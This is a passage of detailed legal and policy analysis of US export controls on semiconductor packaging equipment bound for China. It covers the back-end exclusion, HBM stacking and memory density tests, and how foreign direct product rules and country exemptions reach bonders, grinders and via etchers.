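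A bridge or tunnel connecting the packaging house to an advanced plant does not change the answer. Under the red flag for connected buildings, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the two as a single facility unless it has issued an advisory opinion that resolves the matter, but this affects only the condition about the building. The buyer will still use the bonder for packaging, so the connected packaging house is in the same position as the second customer.

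That customer's packaging line is inside the advanced plant. The building clearly meets one condition, but the sale does not meet the other because packaging does not count as production. The exchange in Topic 29 supports this reading, because the company complained specifically about testers at covered plants and BIS agreed with the company.

The result is odd if the plant also has a line for older power chips. A US company would need a licence to sell an ordinary cleaning tool for that line, but not to ship the bonder that finishes the plant's AI processors.

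The third customer runs a pilot line, where engineers build trial packages before volume production starts. Paragraph (a)(2) covers goods for the development or production of chips, but the exclusion for back-end steps applies only to "production". The EAR defines "development" as all stages before serial production, and its examples include pilot production schemes and the assembly and testing of prototypes. A bonder that assembles prototype packages seems to fit that definition. On a literal reading, the seller needs a licence for the pilot line but not for the volume line beside it.

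This is a reading of the text, not a BIS ruling, and there are reasonable arguments against it. Under the definition, whether work counts as development depends on what comes afterwards. If packaging is not production under paragraph (a)(2), a trial run of packaging does not lead to any production and arguably should not count as development either. If the engineers are working on a new way to package a chip whose design is already final, they may not be developing a chip at all. It would also be odd for BIS to worry more about trial packages than about packages that are ready for sale.

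The literal reading still seems safer for an exporter. BIS wrote both words into paragraph (a)(2) and only one into paragraph (a)(5). It also said in the 2023 rule that it wanted to cover development and product engineering at research plants that do not manufacture in volume. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) confirms that such plants can be covered facilities.

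The same document contains a question similar to the one about the pilot line. The questioner asked whether production or only development occurs at a research plant that makes only prototypes, does not sell them and cannot produce in series. BIS did not decide, but encouraged the questioner to send more details, for example in a request for an advisory opinion.

If the literal reading is right, the rule would be difficult to enforce. Because it also covers changes of use within China, a plant that bought the bonder for its volume line would need permission to use it on the pilot line, even if the two were a few metres apart. The plant could also avoid this requirement by putting the pilot line in a separate, unconnected building where nobody produces chips, because BIS has said that a building used only for development falls outside the rule.

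### Asking BIS for an opinion

Under paragraph (a)(5), exporters can ask BIS for an advisory opinion if they are unsure whether a manufacturing stage is back-end or whether it alters the technology level. They can use the same procedure to ask about other interpretations of the EAR, including the pilot-line problem, which concerns the meaning of "development".

*Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the procedure. A company writes to BIS by post, email or through its website. If it wants to know whether a particular sale needs a licence, it has to supply all the information it has about the parties and the intended use. It also gives the model number where appropriate, the list entry if it knows it, and technical literature describing the machine. BIS can then tell the company whether it needs a licence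 and is likely to get one, but the reply does not bind BIS to issue a licence later.

The seller of the bonder would have to tell BIS which building and production line the machine was for, what kind of chips the plant makes, and whether the engineers there were still working on prototypes. The seller would have to get much of this from the customer, who may not want to share its development plans with the US government.

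An opinion can also take months. In May 2013, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked whether the EAR's new definition of "specially designed" released multipurpose dies, standard chip packages and the integrated circuits made from them. The U.S. Department of Commerce replied seven months later with *Application of "specially designed" to multipurpose die, standard packages, and integrated circuits* (2013), which dealt with packages as products and did not address whether packaging is production.

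Until BIS rules on the pilot line, sellers must interpret the text themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in 2024 that reasonable companies can interpret the chip rules differently and so adopt different compliance policies for similar products. A cautious bonder maker might apply for a licence and, if the plant is Chinese-owned, probably face a presumption of denial. A competitor that believes the exclusion also covers development might ship a similar machine without applying.

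## Memory stacking and other steps that may change a chip's technology level

Stacking memory is among the packaging steps most likely to change a chip's "technology level", which is undefined, and so fall outside the back-end exclusion. Since December 2024, BIS has judged how advanced a memory chip is partly by how much data it holds per square millimetre, which rises with each die added to the stack.

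If a Chinese company only stacks dies it buys, whether paragraph (a)(2) applies to its production line depends on whether stacking changes a chip's technology level.

### How BIS measures memory

In October 2022, BIS counted DRAM as advanced if its "half-pitch" was 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the grid of memory cells, so a smaller half-pitch means smaller cells. Stacking dies cannot change the half-pitch of any of them.

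The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped this test in December 2024. It explained that memory makers could increase density substantially without reaching the 18-nanometre limit, by arranging cells more compactly or stacking DRAM in three dimensions. The test also failed to cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS replaced the old test with two new ones, for memory cell area and memory density, and said they would cover HBM and other stacked memory.

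BIS took its December limits from an industry roadmap, which gives a cell area of 0.00194 square micrometres and a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre for 18-nanometre DRAM. Six weeks later, BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that the roadmap describes a theoretical model, which does not match the DRAM that manufacturers actually make at this generation. BIS loosened both limits to cover more memory and added a third test based on through-silicon vias. Exporters had to comply with the December limits for only a month before the January ones replaced them.

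| Rule | DRAM is advanced if it has any of these |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | A half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
| December 2024 | A cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres; a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre |
| January 2025 | A cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres; a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre; more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

The January figures were still in force on 11 August 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Part 772*. BIS mentions no change to them in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

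Under a note to the definition, the exporter calculates density by dividing the memory's capacity in gigabits by its area in square millimetres. The area used is that of the die for a single die, the footprint (the area covered when seen from above) for a stack, and the area of the package for a stack inside a package. The December version of the note gave capacity in gigabytes, which are eight times as large, although the limit was in gigabits. BIS corrected the unit in January.

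For a single die, the cell area and density tests measure much the same thing. A die completely covered with cells of 0.0026 square micrometres would hold about 0.38 gigabits per square millimetre. The density limit is roughly half of that, which allows for the other circuits that a memory die needs. The two tests give very different results for a stack, because stacking multiplies the capacity above each square millimetre without changing the area of each cell.

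### Eight dies on one footprint

A DRAM die that holds 16 gigabits and measures 110 square millimetres has a density of 16 ÷ 110, or about 0.15 gigabits per square millimetre, which is below both the December limit and the current one.

A bonder can stack eight of these dies without changing their memory cells. The capacity rises to 128 gigabits, but the footprint is still 110 square millimetres, so the density is 128 ÷ 110, or about 1.16 gigabits per square millimetre. This is almost six times the current limit. Even two dies have a density of 0.29, which is just over the stricter December limit.

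A larger package would lower the density, but it would have to cover at least 640 square millimetres to bring this stack down to 0.20. Using older dies would not help much either, because each die in a stack of eight needs a density of only slightly more than 0.025 to put the stack over the limit. The die in the example has nearly six times that density. Practically any HBM stack therefore counts as an advanced-node chip, however old the process used to make its dies.

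The same is true of some ordinary memory. Two of the example dies in a package of 150 square millimetres have a density of 0.21. The end-use rule's density test does not require vias, so it applies equally to dies connected with wires around the edge. BIS was more selective when it put finished HBM on the control list. That entry, 3A090.c, covers memory with a bandwidth (the rate at which data can move in and out) of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS chose this measure so that the entry would apply to HBM and leave out general consumer memory.

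### What "technology level" could mean

The natural meaning of "technology level" is the generation of the manufacturing process, such as 16/14 nanometres for logic or 18 nanometres for DRAM. On this reading, stacking never changes the technology level, because each die has the same cells after bonding as before. The rule's history supports this reading. BIS wrote the exclusion in October 2023, when the test for DRAM was still half-pitch, which stacking cannot change. BIS changed the DRAM definition 14 months later without amending the exclusion, and said it did not intend to change the current impact of the end-use controls.

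Alternatively, a step might alter the technology level if it turns a chip that is not advanced into one that is. Stacking does this to the dies in the example, but not to better dies that were already advanced. Under this reading, a plant that stacked older dies would be engaged in production, while one that stacked the newest and densest dies would qualify for the exclusion. It is hard to see why BIS would want that result.

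A third possibility is that any change in the figures BIS uses to define advanced chips counts as a change of level. This would cover all memory stacking, but also far too much else. A 16-gigabit die of 70 square millimetres has a density of 0.23 gigabits per square millimetre. If a contractor puts it in a package of 100 square millimetres, the density falls to 0.16, because the note now requires the exporter to use the area of the package. The exclusion does not apply if a step "alters" the level, whether up or down, so this reading, taken literally, would rule it out for even the simplest packaging of a single memory chip.

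None of these is fully satisfactory, but there is a good textual argument for treating stacking as production. BIS's note on density refers to the "monolithic die, package, or stack comprising the DRAM integrated circuit". If the integrated circuit can be the whole stack, it does not exist until someone stacks the dies, and the company that does so is making an advanced chip out of parts. Paragraph (a)(5) itself refers to the technology level of the "integrated circuit". BIS uses the term broadly elsewhere too. In comments on the January rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) discusses a list entry for design software that combines several dies into a "multi-chip" integrated circuit.

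BIS also seems to have chosen the DRAM wording deliberately. Flash memory manufacturers often put several dies in one package too, but BIS gives no instructions for adding up their layers. It wrote a rule about stacks only for DRAM, the kind of memory used in HBM, and said it was concerned about workarounds, "especially the production of high bandwidth memory for advanced computing ICs".

The best evidence on the other side is BIS's explanation of the January 2025 changes. BIS wrote that the December definition did not match real DRAM production and so failed to restrict exports for HBM and other advanced uses. But an ordinary eight-die stack was already far above the December density limit. If BIS had regarded stacking as production, the December definition would have covered every HBM stacking plant in China, and BIS would have had less reason to say that the definition failed to restrict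 HBM. BIS was probably thinking only about the plants that make the dies. Because BIS was not addressing the exclusion directly, its explanation is evidence of what it assumed, not a ruling.

On balance, the text favours treating HBM stacking as production, but BIS's explanations suggest that it did not have stacking plants in mind. A seller who relied on the exclusion would have a respectable argument but would take a real risk. BIS could settle the matter by adding a sentence to paragraph (a)(5) that either defines the technology level by the process that made each die or removes HBM stacking from the exclusion by name. Naming HBM would be better than relying on density, because a density test would also affect contractors that package memory for phones and ordinary computers.

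### When the die is already advanced

The test based on vias complicates the argument because it can classify a die as advanced before anyone stacks it. BIS's *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a set of slides from after the January 2025 rule, helps explain why the agency added the test. The slides list HBM3 as the "best HBM die production" for the December limits on cell area and density, and the older HBM2 for the January limits. This seems to mean that a plant could have stayed within the December limits and still made dies good enough for HBM3, while the January limits reduced that to HBM2.

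BIS still wanted to identify plants that make HBM2 dies, but cell area and density alone don't distinguish them from plants that make older memory for other purposes. The number of vias does, since ordinary DRAM does not need thousands of vertical connections through the silicon. HBM4 reportedly has more than 20,000 vias, which is about seven times the limit if the figure is for each die, as seems likely.

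Under the same slides, vias count whether they are "filled or unfilled at the die stage". A die can therefore become advanced once an etching machine has cut the holes, before they are filled with copper and long before the die is bonded. The building where the etching happens is then an advanced facility, even if the memory cells are old and large. A US company that sells a cleaning tool for making those dies needs a licence if it knows about the vias.

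If the die in the density example were a real HBM die with more than 3,000 vias, it would probably now be advanced too, despite its density of 0.15. This closes the gap at the plant that makes the dies, but it weakens one argument for covering the plant that stacks them. Before January 2025, stacking could turn such dies into an advanced chip. Now the dies are already advanced when they arrive, so a stacking company can say that its work does not change their status.

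The via test does not affect the argument that the stack is a new integrated circuit, because that argument does not depend on whether the dies are already advanced. Stacking may also still be the step that makes some memory advanced. A manufacturer could design a die with large cells, low density and 2,900 vias that would not be advanced under any of the three tests. A stack of eight such dies would be advanced under the density test. If stacking did not count as production, neither the plant that made the dies nor the plant that joined them would be an advanced facility, although the finished stack would meet BIS's definition of an advanced chip.

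Cutting the vias is a clearer case. A Chinese packaging contractor that buys finished DRAM wafers without vias and cuts 5,000 into each die has taken the dies from below one of BIS's limits to above it. The work may also fail the other condition of the exclusion, because etching holes through silicon is more like front-end work than assembly, even when a packaging company does it. BIS added the via test so that the age of the memory cells would not decide the matter, which weakens the argument the contractor could make that the cells are no newer than before.

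### Bonding one processor die on top of another

Chip companies can also stack logic by joining one die to another with hybrid bonding, for example to add circuits above a processor without widening the package. BIS's tests treat this differently from memory stacking, although the two seem very similar.

The end-use rule's tests for logic concern the process generation and the shape of the transistors, and bonding changes neither. Two 28-nanometre dies with flat transistors remain so when stacked. If a die in the stack is advanced, it became so at the plant that fabricated it. The rule has no density test for logic, so adding layers does not bring a stack closer to any threshold.

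For finished AI chips on the control list, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses a measure called "performance density." This is a chip's total processing performance divided by the area of its logic dies, counting only dies with non-planar transistors. In 2023, someone asked BIS how to measure that area when dies are stacked. BIS replied that exporters should count the area of every level when logic is stacked on logic, but leave out HBM because it is memory.

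A logic die with an area of 400 square millimetres and a performance score of 2,000 has a performance density of 5. Stacking two of these dies doubles the score to 4,000, but BIS's method counts the area of both dies, 800 square millimetres, so the density is still 5. If BIS had told exporters to use the stack's footprint, as it later did for DRAM, the density would have doubled to 10.

The guidance applies to listed chips, not the equipment that plants buy, so it does not settle what the end-use rule means. But it shows that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not automatically treat a stack as denser than its parts. In the same answers, BIS told exporters to leave out any chiplet (a small die designed to work with others in one package) that has planar transistors, even if it shares a package with non-planar chiplets. BIS therefore looks at each die's transistors separately,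 which supports applying the exclusion to hybrid bonding of finished logic dies.

The exclusion would be harder to apply if the plant bonded wafers partway through fabrication and then built more circuitry on them. The plant could say that bonding is a packaging technique, but a step in the middle of making a wafer is not obviously a back-end step. The seller would have to know where the bonder fits into the customer's process, because a hybrid bonder that works on whole wafers might be used in either fabrication or packaging.

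Another Commerce Department regulation takes the opposite approach to 3D packaging. eCFR's *§ 231.107 Legacy semiconductor*, part of the rules that accompany CHIPS Act subsidies, defines which chips are old enough to count as "legacy". A chip is not legacy if it uses advanced 3D integration, such as directly attached dies or through-silicon vias, and this is the main test at a packaging plant. Under such a definition, both HBM stacking and hybrid bonding of logic would change a chip's technology level, however old the dies were.

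The subsidy rule has no effect on export licences, and it measures DRAM differently from the export rules. In June 2026 it still used an 18-nanometre half-pitch. But it shows that the department can include packaging in a definition of advanced chips. BIS has done this only indirectly, through memory density.

### Interposers, thinning and final test

Mounting a processor and its HBM on an interposer probably does more for AI performance than any other packaging step. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security described HBM stacks as an important part of the "production" process for advanced computing chips. Someone who wanted to bring interposer work within the end-use rule could start from that description.

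The argument is still weak, because making a chip more useful is different from changing its technology level. The processor has the same transistors before and after mounting, and the HBM has the same cells, vias and number of layers. Mounting does change the HBM's place on the control list. A loose stack falls under 3A090.c, but once it is in a package whose main function is processing, the exporter classifies the package as a whole.

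BIS knows that packaging can take a chip over a performance limit. In a January 2025 rule, it described how a customer might order dies with fewer transistors than the number that should make a foundry suspicious, then have a packaging company combine them into a product that exceeds the limits in 3A090. BIS responded by adding up the transistors in all the advanced logic dies in the final package. Two dies with 20 billion transistors each count as 40 billion, which is above the basic threshold of 30 billion for clearing a packaged chip without an assurance from its designer. BIS referred to "performance" and "transistor count" in the rule. It did not say that the packaging company had changed the technology level of the dies, and the new checks would have been an odd way to deal with such a change.

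Thinning a wafer is usually simpler because it doesn't change the area, capacity or cells of each die, so none of BIS's figures changes. HBM wafers raise a small complication because the holes for their vias usually stop partway through the wafer until grinding exposes the lower ends. BIS describes a through-silicon via as an electrical connection that passes completely through a wafer or die. On a very literal reading, grinding would turn thousands of these holes into through-silicon vias and so make the die advanced.

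BIS probably does not read the definition that way, because it counts unfilled holes, which are not electrical connections either. It seems to care whether the die has the structure needed for stacking, and the die has that structure once the plant cuts the holes. Thinning should therefore qualify for the exclusion even for HBM, although a cautious seller of grinders might want confirmation.

Final test normally leaves the chip unchanged. The exception would be a test stage at which the plant also disables faulty parts of a memory, which lowers its capacity and therefore its density. It would be perverse to treat that as making an advanced chip. Final test also may not reveal how advanced the package is. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that in practice only the company that assembles a package, not one that provides only test services, can verify its transistor count.

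### Which steps probably count

In the table, "covered" means that a step probably counts as production under paragraph (a)(2) and so falls outside the exclusion. Whether the seller needs a licence still depends on the item, the destination and what the seller knows. These are interpretations of the text, and BIS could read it differently.

| Step | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting more than 3,000 vias into a DRAM die | Likely covered | The die crosses one of BIS's limits, and etching silicon may not be a back-end step |
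| Stacking DRAM dies that are not yet advanced | Likely covered | Density rises above the limit, although BIS's explanation in January 2025 points the other way |
| Stacking HBM dies that are already advanced | Unclear | The stack may be a new integrated circuit with a higher density, but the status and cells of each die stay the same |
| Hybrid bonding of finished logic dies | Likely excluded | The transistors do not change, and BIS assesses each die separately |
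| Bonding logic wafers during fabrication | Unclear | The step may belong to the front end |
| Mounting processors and HBM on an interposer | Likely excluded | Performance rises, but the transistors and memory cells do not change |
| Thinning a wafer | Likely excluded | Cell area, density and capacity stay the same, and BIS seems to count vias before the grinder exposes them |
| Final test | Likely excluded | The test checks the chip without making it more advanced |

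## How far US rules reach packaging tools made abroad

Even where a packaging step counts as production, the rule on advanced chip plants applies only to items subject to the EAR. A bonder built in the United States is always subject to the EAR, but many of the leading bonders, grinders and dicing saws come from Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Singapore. A Japanese grinder that a Japanese company ships to China is subject to the EAR only if the machine has a connection to the United States that the regulations recognise.

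US rules can reach a packaging tool because of where it was made, the value of its American parts, or the technology behind it. BIS relied mainly on technology when it extended its controls to more foreign chip equipment in December 2024.

### US origin and US parts

A US-made item stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. If a Korean packaging company buys an American grinder and sells it to a Chinese packaging company ten years later, the Korean company has to check whether the sale needs a US licence.

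Under the "de minimis" rule, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, normally 25 per cent for products going to China. The exporter calculates this share by adding up the value of the US parts that would need a licence if sent to China on their own.

This definition keeps the controlled share low for packaging tools. Suppose a bonder sells for $1 million and contains $400,000 of American cameras, motors and chips. If only $50,000 of those parts would need a licence for China, the controlled share is 5 per cent, not 40. Many ordinary chips fall under 3A991, which has only anti-terrorism controls, so they usually do not count. A bonder could therefore be made largely of American parts and still fall outside US jurisdiction.

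BIS can also set the threshold at zero, so that any US content brings a foreign-made item under US rules. It did this in December 2024 for certain chip tools that contain US-made chips. The new control on data centres works similarly. Morrison Foerster calls it a "see-through" provision because US-origin AI chips stay controlled even inside a foreign product.

### The equipment rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its December 2024 rule that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying chip tools made outside the United States. Many of these tools still depended on US technology, because they were made with it or contained chips that could not have been made without it. BIS therefore created two foreign direct product rules, one based mainly on where a tool is going and the other on who is buying it.

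The first, which BIS calls the semiconductor manufacturing equipment rule, brings a foreign-made tool under US jurisdiction if it meets three conditions:

- The tool matches one of the named paragraphs in 3B001 or 3B002, two of the strictest equipment entries.
- It has a link to US technology or software, which can be as slight as a chip inside it.
- The exporter knows that it is going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

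Jurisdiction does not depend on the buyer's identity or plans. Most of the named paragraphs cover front-end machines, such as those for lithography and deposition. None covers bonders, grinders or dicing saws, though two cover etchers used to make HBM.

Paragraph 3B001.c.4 covers machines that cut the holes for through-silicon vias. It applies only if the machine can cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide (for example, 50 micrometres deep and 5 wide), at more than 7 micrometres a minute, with depth varying by no more than 2 per cent across the wafer. BIS believes that the ratio separates advanced packaging from older processes.

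Paragraph 3B001.c.3 covers "reveal" etchers, which work on the back of the wafer after grinding. The grinder stops just short of the vias, and the etcher removes the remaining silicon to expose them. The paragraph covers only etchers that can correct for the uneven thickness left by grinding and detect when they have reached the vias. BIS describes them as equipment for packaging chips such as HBM.

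A South Korean company that sells a via etcher of this kind to a Chinese packaging house will therefore need a US licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls. The back-end exclusion does not change this, because the requirement depends on the list entry and the destination. BIS would consider the application case by case unless an end-use or end-user control also applied. One might apply, because a packaging house that cuts enough vias into memory dies can count as an advanced plant. By listing two etchers, BIS has covered sales to packaging houses that its end-use rule mostly does not reach.

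### The Footnote 5 rule

The second rule covers many more tools but far fewer buyers. It applies to companies that BIS has marked with Footnote 5 on the Entity List because they support, or could support, advanced chip production in China. The law firm Covington counted 16 of them in December 2024, including affiliates of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and Fujian Jinhua, which makes memory chips.

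The tools include nearly everything in 3B991 and all of 3B992, so the rule can cover bonders, probers and grinders for thin wafers. They also include items in 3B993 and 3B994, the intermediate entries for chipmaking equipment, and in parts of 3B001 and 3B002. BIS left out the paragraphs that the equipment rule already covers. Specially designed parts also count, so the rule can cover a replacement bonding head as well as the bonder.

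A tool on this list comes under US jurisdiction if it has the necessary link to US technology and the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that a marked company is involved. The marked company may be the buyer, the end user or an intermediary that receives the shipment. The rule also covers a listed item that will go into equipment a marked company has ordered. If a Malaysian company makes a specially designed part for a Chinese bonder and knows that a marked SMIC affiliate has ordered the bonder, the part is subject to the EAR.

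The back-end exclusion does not apply to this rule, so the exporter does not have to ask whether the buyer will use the tool for packaging. The rule applies in the same way to a bonder for a marked company's packaging line and one for its research laboratory.

The rule is easier to avoid when a marked company sends its wafers to an outside contractor. If the contractor buys and uses the bonder, the marked company is not a party to the sale, even if the machine processes only that company's chips. If the marked company pays for the bonder and has it delivered to the contractor, it is the purchaser and the rule applies, although both arrangements could produce the same number of finished AI processors.

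### Why one chip is enough

Under earlier foreign direct product rules, BIS looked at how a company had made the product that it was exporting. Under both December rules, it can also look at how another company made a part inside that product, which Covington describes as a new approach. In the case of a bonder for a marked company, the link might have four steps:

1. A US company develops technology for an etching machine, and the technology falls under one of the entries named in the rule.
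2. A toolmaker uses the technology to build an etcher, in the United States or elsewhere.
3. A factory in Taiwan uses the etcher to make a control chip.
4. A company in Singapore puts the chip in its bonder.

The bonder is now subject to the EAR if a marked company is buying it, even if the Singapore company has never bought anything from an American supplier. There is no minimum value for the chip, which may be worth a few dollars in a machine that costs hundreds of thousands.

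A bonder maker is unlikely to know which machines a factory used to make the chips in its tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with this by adding Red Flag 26, which applies to any foreign tool that matches a named list entry and contains at least one chip. BIS said its supply-chain data showed US tools were so common in chip factories that it could presume every chip had passed through at least one. The exporter has to resolve the red flag before shipping, or treat the tool as within the product scope of the rule.

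In principle, an exporter can overcome the presumption by showing that no relevant US tool was used to make the chips. It would have to trace each chip to the factory that fabricated it and the contractors that tested and packaged it, because BIS counts testing and packaging as production for this purpose. A modern bonder has cameras, motor controllers and a computer, each with chips from several suppliers. Few companies could trace every chip in a whole machine, and a single untraceable chip would leave the red flag unresolved.

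The factory test covers only factories outside the United States. By itself, it would have brought a bonder with a Taiwanese chip under US jurisdiction, but might not have covered one with a chip made in Texas. BIS closed this gap with its zero threshold for US content. If a marked company is buying a tool in the named equipment entries, one US-made chip brings the tool under the EAR, provided that the chip has an entry in the list's categories for electronics, computers, or telecommunications and information security. An ordinary 3A991 chip is enough, although the de minimis calculation would normally ignore it.

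### Which exporters are exempt

An exporter may not need a licence even if its tool is subject to the EAR. BIS exempted many exports from partner countries, which removes most of the December rules' effect on packaging tools.

Supplement No. 4 to Part 742 of the EAR names 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan, Israel or Malaysia. Under the equipment rule, an exporter in one of the 33 countries does not need the licence that the list entry otherwise requires, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country.

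The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its choice of exempt countries by saying that their governments belong to multilateral export-control groups and have the authority to control important chip equipment. But the Netherlands keeps its exemption even if it does not use that authority to control a given tool. Group membership does not fully explain the choice either, since South Korea belongs to the main group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, and is not exempt.

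An exporter in a country outside the supplement can be exempt from the equipment rule's licence requirement if that country has "equivalent" controls. BIS considers controls equivalent only if the country has the item on its own control list and applies the same licence review policy as the United States. A country that lists equipment for etching vias but routinely approves sales to China would not qualify. The condition gives governments a reason to copy US controls, because their companies can then deal with one licensing authority instead of two.

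The exemption's wording leaves some doubt about whether end-use controls still apply. The exemption removes the licence requirement attached to the list entry, but the etcher remains subject to the EAR, and exporters have to assess end use separately. On a literal reading, a Dutch company might still need a licence under §744.23 to sell a via etcher to an advanced memory plant in China. BIS probably did not intend this, because the exemption would then be of little use for sales to the plants the controls mainly target.

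The Footnote 5 rule has its own licence conditions, which depend on the tool, the country it ships from and the seller's headquarters. For tools in 3B991 and 3B992, an exporter outside China needs a licence only if both of these are true:

- It is shipping from a country outside Country Group A:5, a group of close US partners that includes South Korea but not Singapore.
- Its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country outside the supplement.

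BIS applies stricter rules to tools classified under 3B993. A company shipping one from South Korea needs a licence unless South Korea has equivalent controls, and a Dutch company needs one if it ships from Singapore. A Chinese-owned seller needs a licence wherever it ships from. These rules affect some via etchers but not bonders or grinders.

### Four tools and two buyers

The table applies these rules to four hypothetical tools. A local company with no foreign parent makes each tool and ships it from its own country directly to a buyer in China. Each tool contains at least one chip made with US tools, but its controlled US content is below 25 per cent. The table also assumes that all four tools match 3B991, although the hybrid bonder and the grinder might not.

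| Tool | Sold to a Footnote 5 company | Sold to an unlisted packaging house |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch hybrid bonder | Subject to the EAR, but no licence: the Netherlands is in Group A:5 | Not subject to the EAR |
| Japanese grinder | Subject to the EAR, but no licence: Japan is in Group A:5 | Not subject to the EAR |
| South Korean thermocompression bonder | Subject to the EAR, but no licence: from South Korea, only 3B993 tools can need one | Not subject to the EAR |
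| Singapore-made bonder | Licence needed | Not subject to the EAR |

Only one of the eight sales needs a US licence. The right-hand column is the same throughout because the equipment rule does not cover these tools and no marked company is involved. The end-use rule therefore cannot apply to those sales, even if BIS repealed the back-end exclusion.

An American bonder maker, unlike its Dutch and South Korean competitors, would need a licence to sell to the marked company, because its product is subject to the EAR from the start and the ordinary Entity List rules apply. US toolmakers complained about much the same imbalance when they objected to unilateral controls on unlisted equipment.

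Whether a sale to a marked buyer needs a licence can depend on the seller's home country and the factory's location. If the South Korean company moved production to Malaysia and shipped from there, it would need a licence, because Malaysia is outside Group A:5 and South Korea is not in the supplement. A Dutch company shipping its own 3B991 bonders from Malaysia would not need one, because the Netherlands is in the supplement. An American company would need one, since the United States is not in the supplement either.

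It is unclear whether the rule applies if the seller in Singapore is a subsidiary of a Dutch group. The rule covers a company that "is headquartered or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered" outside the supplement countries. A subsidiary with its own head office in Singapore seems to meet the first half of that phrase, but it also fits a separate BIS provision for companies with parents in supplement countries, under which only 3B993 tools need a licence.

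A Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands could ship a 3B991 bonder to a marked company without a licence under the Footnote 5 rule. BIS made Chinese ownership decisive for 3B993 tools shipped from any country, but not for 3B991 tools shipped from Group A:5 countries such as the Netherlands. This may matter if Chinese toolmakers expand into hybrid bonding by buying foreign companies.

The Singapore company can also cite these gaps in its licence application. As under §744.23, BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign equivalent needs no licence, unless the buyer's entry on the Entity List sets a different policy. The South Korean bonder in the table might be such an equivalent. BIS could still refuse, but a South Korean competitor could then make the sale freely.

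### After the tool reaches China

The exemptions depend on who is selling, so a tool can lose them when it is resold. Suppose the Dutch company sells its hybrid bonder to an unlisted packaging house in Shanghai. That sale is outside the EAR. If the packaging house later sells the machine to a marked company elsewhere in China, the Footnote 5 rule applies, and the packaging house needs a US licence because its ultimate parent is in a country not listed in the supplement.

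If the Dutch company's own Chinese subsidiary made the second sale, it would not need a license for a 3B991 bonder. For transfers within a country, BIS looks only at the ultimate parent, so the ambiguity about subsidiaries in Singapore does not apply.

Moving a machine does not always count as a transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a tool that an exporter sends to a warehouse and later installs at the intended user's factory. The second move changes neither the user nor the use, so no new licence requirement arises. This is sensible for ordinary deliveries, but it makes the exporter's knowledge at the time of shipping very important.

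BIS would find it hard to enforce the requirement against the Shanghai packaging house. A Chinese company with no American business has less to lose by breaking US law than a Dutch toolmaker with customers and suppliers in the United States, and it might not know that a machine from the Netherlands had become subject to US regulations. The toolmaker may still have some influence through spare parts and servicing, but its exemption also covers the 3B991 parts it would send from the Netherlands.

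### Tools that neither rule covers

Both December rules exclude any foreign tool that matches none of the named list entries, however many chips it contains and whoever buys it. They probably don't cover moulding presses, reflow ovens or most memory testers. A Singapore company can sell any of these to a marked company without a US licence, unless the machine has enough controlled US content to be subject to the EAR in the usual way.

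By contrast, §744.23 and the Entity List can both cover an unlisted press made in the US. But these catch-all controls apply only to items under US jurisdiction, and BIS has used an item list to decide whether most foreign packaging tools fall under it, so a similar foreign press has to be on a list before the controls can apply.

Two older BIS foreign direct product rules for companies on the Entity List apply to any foreign-produced item that is the direct product of certain US technology, or that comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. The item itself does not have to match a list entry. Unlike the December rules, however, the older rules have no provision for products that merely contain such an item. A press built in an ordinary machine shop would probably fall outside the older rules because its manufacturer did not use the relevant US technology, and outside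 the newer ones because it has no list entry.

BIS could combine the two approaches and cover any product that contains a chip and is going to a marked company. Because BIS presumes that every chip has a link to US tools, this would cover moulding presses and ovens, but also unrelated goods such as coffee machines. The list keeps this very broad theory of jurisdiction within tolerable limits. It would be better to add the packaging tools that matter to the list, or to cover items containing chips only when a marked company will use them in chip production.

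An AI treaty would not have quite the same problem, because each member could control exports from its own territory. Japan can require a licence to export a Japanese grinder whether or not it contains an American chip. The United States has had to rely on connections to American technology because it is trying to regulate sales between other countries.

### Changes in 2026

The November 2026 rule does not seem to change any of this. In its overview, Morrison Foerster says BIS kept the worldwide scope of a separate foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips, but describes no change to the two equipment rules.

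In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule extending its controls on certain listed companies to their affiliates. This could widen the Footnote 5 rule to cover a packaging subsidiary that has no mark of its own. BIS suspended the affiliates rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, an exporter dealing with an unlisted subsidiary must still find out whether the marked parent is a party to the sale.

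A bill in Congress could have a greater effect by pressuring the countries that BIS exempted. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add three China-focused export-control measures to the annual defence bill. By late November, the defence bill included the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act.

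According to *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, the act would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had comparable restrictions on exporting and servicing chip equipment. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to equipment from those countries. For the tools it covered, the act would replace an exemption based on a country's legal authority with one based on its actual restrictions.

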